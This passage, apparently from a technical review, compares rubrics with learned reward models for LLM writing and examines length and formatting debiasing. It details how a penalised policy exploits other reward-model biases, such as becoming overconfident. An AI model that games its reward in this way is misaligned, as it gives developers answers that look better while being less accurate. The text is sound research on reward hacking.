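| Writers' edits | About 130 hours and $4,200 for the first 1,057 paragraphs | Writers with training in creative writing | Nine professional writers |
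| Story preferences | About $10,000 for annotation and its software | A mixture of readers, authors and language models | Human annotators |

Edits took far less of people's time, although the edited texts were also much shorter. Edits are probably the most efficient way to improve sentences, because a single paragraph contains about eight specific corrections. But they can't show whether a report covers the right topics or whether a plot works. StoryReward's training pairs needed little new human work, but about half of them reflect a language model's preferences instead of a reader's.

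Rubrics require more scoring than a reward model once training begins. With 13 criteria and eight reports per question, the judge gives about 100 marks for each question, while a reward model scores each report once. But a developer can read a rubric and change any weight that looks wrong.

None of these experiments shows that people prefer the writing of a policy trained on the learned criteria. Lv and colleagues trained a policy but relied on an LLM judge. The other two teams had people judge the results, but instead of training a policy, these teams only selected among 16 to 20 existing texts. A flaw in a reward model does less damage in that kind of selection than in reinforcement learning.

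### How much of taste can a rubric express?

Rubrics also have a limitation that reward models don't share, because some of what people like may be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* tested this by comparing a model that saw only a story's marks on written criteria with one that also read the story. Both predicted votes in an online writing forum. The measure was how often a model scored a popular story above an unpopular one, where guessing gives 0.5. The criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured this share of the predictable preference:

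(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

Adding more criteria hardly helped. For experts' lists of the best stories, however, the criteria did as well as the full model. Rubrics may therefore suit expert judgments better than popular taste. This is encouraging for the report rubrics, although the study didn't include research reports.

When the full model and the criteria-based model ranked different stories first for a prompt, the readers' favourite was the full model's top story about 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's. In a set of stories about a necromancer, the criteria-based model gave a higher score to a scene between a master and an apprentice, which had full marks for rising tension and a satisfying ending but zero for voice. The full model gave a higher score to a first-person account with full marks for voice but zero for the other two. Readers didn't vote on these stories,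 so we don't know which they would have preferred.

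## Does penalising length or formatting in the reward work?

A reward model may score answers higher just for being long or using bold type, whatever criteria it learns from. Developers can try to remove this bias, which usually makes answers shorter or plainer but can also make them worse in ways the developers don't measure.

### Three ways to remove a surface feature

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the reward:

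*R*′ = *R* − α × length

The developer chooses α. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) applies the same idea earlier, during reward model training. It treats each reward as a quality score plus a fixed amount per unit of length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers formatting, which it measures by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type.

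A second approach uses regression to remove the effect of length, as Arena's style control does for human votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for an LLM judge's choices. The regression includes the difference in length, which model wrote the answer and how hard the instruction was. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate.

Before this correction, a version of GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, those win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust its rankings for length, so the gain, if real, suggests that the judge had favoured longer answers more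 than human voters did.

The third approach, used in *ODIN* (2024), trains separate outputs for length and quality. Zhang and colleagues used the same design to correct for bold type. The two outputs are trained so that their sum predicts people's choices, but reinforcement learning uses only the quality output.

In the ODIN experiments, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared answers to 60 prompts at each of several average lengths. They preferred policies trained with ODIN to policies trained with a length penalty subtracted from the reward, though they had instructions to value brevity.

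The new reward model still favoured long answers more than that correlation suggests. It matched people's choices 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so the model must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs (0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546), compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model by the same calculation. The correlation fell much further because it pools answers to different prompts, while these percentages compare two answers to the same prompt.

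### What happened to a policy with a length penalty

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested whether a penalty has side effects. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored its answers, and the full reward was:

*R*′ = *R* − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The experiment tested λ at 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, giving 12 training runs. Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

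| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% at λ = 8. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user questioned it, did not clearly change.

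The policy trained without a penalty was as accurate and well calibrated as the original model, so the penalty must have caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy on open questions at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 could mostly be due to chance.

Accuracy fell by fifteen percentage points while stated confidence rose by only four, so most of the extra calibration error came from wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a shift from length to overconfidence. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds length, and that the reward model then favoured the more confident answers. This is plausible, since other studies they review found that reward models score confident wording higher. But they did not test this explanation, and they did not count refusals, which would also lower accuracy.

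The penalty was also strong for a policy that had little padding to remove. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens. The reward model's developers had also already selected its training data to limit length bias. At λ = 8, cutting an answer by 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points, and in the Bradley–Terry formula a lead that large means a 94% chance of being preferred. A milder penalty on a more verbose policy might do less harm.

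The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Its answers were only a paragraph or two long. Nobody measured whether the shorter answers were less complete or coherent, or whether people preferred them.

### Why removing one cue can strengthen another

If a developer stops a reward model from giving undeserved credit for one feature, such as length, the policy can still earn reward from other features the model wrongly credits. The change may even make one of those features easier to exploit.

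Suppose a reward model gives credit for length and for confidence, neither of which makes an answer better. Confident answers tend to be shorter because they leave out phrases such as "it depends", so the two features have a correlation ρ of −0.6. In a simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, with a KL penalty of strength 1, training changes the policy's averages by these amounts:

- **Length:** *a* + ρ*b*
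- **Confidence:** *b* + ρ*a*

Here *a* is the reward for one standard deviation of length, and *b* is the reward for one standard deviation of confidence. With *b* fixed at 1, the results in standard deviations are:

| Reward for length (*a*) | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original reward) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0 (length credit removed) | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| −1 (length penalised) | −1.6 | +1.6 |

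The reward for confidence is the same in every row. The first row also rewards length, and confidence rises by only 0.4 because a policy that writes longer answers also hedges more. Confidence rises by 1.0 when length is not rewarded, and by more when length is penalised.

The side effect of removing the length credit depends on how length correlates with confidence. If confident answers tended to be longer, with a correlation of +0.6, removing the credit would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.6 to 1.0, partly correcting that bias too. Lamparth and colleagues use "bias substitution" for any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, when true quality fails to improve. The term therefore covers some cases in which no new bias has replaced the old one.

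### Why a fixed set of answers can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a stored set of answers. In the example, they would find that the reward for length had fallen from 1 to 0 and the reward for confidence was still 1, so the correction would look like a complete success. They would see the rise in confidence only if they trained a policy and read its answers.

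Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four starting policies that, with the same reward model, correction and test set, result in a success, a success with side effects, a substitution and an overcorrection. Adding the true quality of every stored answer to the test would not help, because the outcome also depends on how features occur together in the policy's own writing.

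The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, reward models that scored better on a benchmark of stored answers still tended to train better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.61.

They also tested two published length corrections on real reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the highest-scoring one before and after correction. The first method, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.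 Three of the five reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

A correction can pass the first test and fail the second because some prompts need longer answers than others. A curve fitted across all prompts mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, so it can subtract too much or too little within a prompt.

This correction had small practical effects. Answers selected after it won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with answers selected before it. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

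The second method, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It did better, with win rates above 50% for four of the five reward models and 46.2% for the other. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed the second method, so an independent test would be useful.

### What to measure on the trained policy's answers

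Lamparth and colleagues recommend training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, or at least using each reward to select answers from many candidates, and then comparing the results. Developers should measure correctness as well as length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. The judge of quality should use different criteria from the reward, because shared criteria could lead to the same mistakes.

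They also recommend reporting the spread of reward scores before and after correction. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but makes a fixed KL penalty twice as strong relative to the reward. The policy would then stay closer to the original model, and a developer might mistake this for an effect of removing the bias.

If quality falls, the next step is to try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the uncorrected reward, the full version was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

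For long-form text, a test for side effects should also measure completeness and coherence, because a policy can shorten a report by dropping a necessary section or the sentences that connect its points. Even then, the test could rule out side effects only on the qualities it measures.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found that none provided the evidence needed to confirm that its correction worked. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Twelve reported better results from the trained policy but did not check it against a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

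The survey implies that a lower correlation with length is weak evidence of better answers. The 30 corrections did not necessarily fail, since the standard is strict and most of the works came out before anyone had proposed it. A correction that clearly improves answers may still be worth using even if it makes them slightly more confident.

There is even less evidence on formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested their correction for bias toward bold type on the reward model, not on a policy trained with it. A length penalty will also tend to reduce formatting, whether or not the developer wants that, because a short answer has less room for headings and lists.

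### Is some penalty still necessary?

Reinforcement learning with an uncorrected reward often makes answers longer without making them better, but alternatives to penalising length also have drawbacks. *ODIN* found that a stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length, but it also kept the policy close to the original model and lowered its win score. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the longer answer loses, but this barely improved agreement with people about length.

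Lamparth and colleagues still consider corrections unavoidable for rewards learned from preferences, and some of the works they surveyed report clear gains. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026), a curved correction for length produced shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates in all seven settings. LLMs judged those comparisons, so the win rates don't show whether people would agree.

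A simple penalty may also have little effect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting a length penalty during repeated rounds of training and adding a length term to DPO each shortened answers only to a limited extent. The paper proposes a competing method, which reduced length more.

Correcting for length on every prompt can make a reward model worse at recognising when people want a long answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, tested such corrections. One balanced the training pairs so that longer answers didn't win more often, and another gave the reward model two outputs, as ODIN does. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the model less accurate at predicting people's choices. On prompts where people had preferred the longer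 answer, both more than doubled its failure rate.

The balanced reward also produced a worse policy as judged by GPT-4o. The policy's answers won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. As well as preventing padding, the correction shortened answers from an average of 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125.

Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policy won 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one won 28%. The resulting policy's answers were also shorter (228 tokens versus 261). This evidence comes from a single training run with no human judges, but letting the weight vary makes sense when some questions need more explanation than others.

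That flexibility matters even more for reports. A penalty of eight points per 100 tokens would take 40 points from a report for an extra 500 tokens, even if they contained a section the reader had asked for. LongWriter-Zero avoids this by setting a separate length range for each request. Developers could compare the two approaches by training one policy with each and having people judge the answers separately for prompts that need a paragraph and prompts that need several pages.
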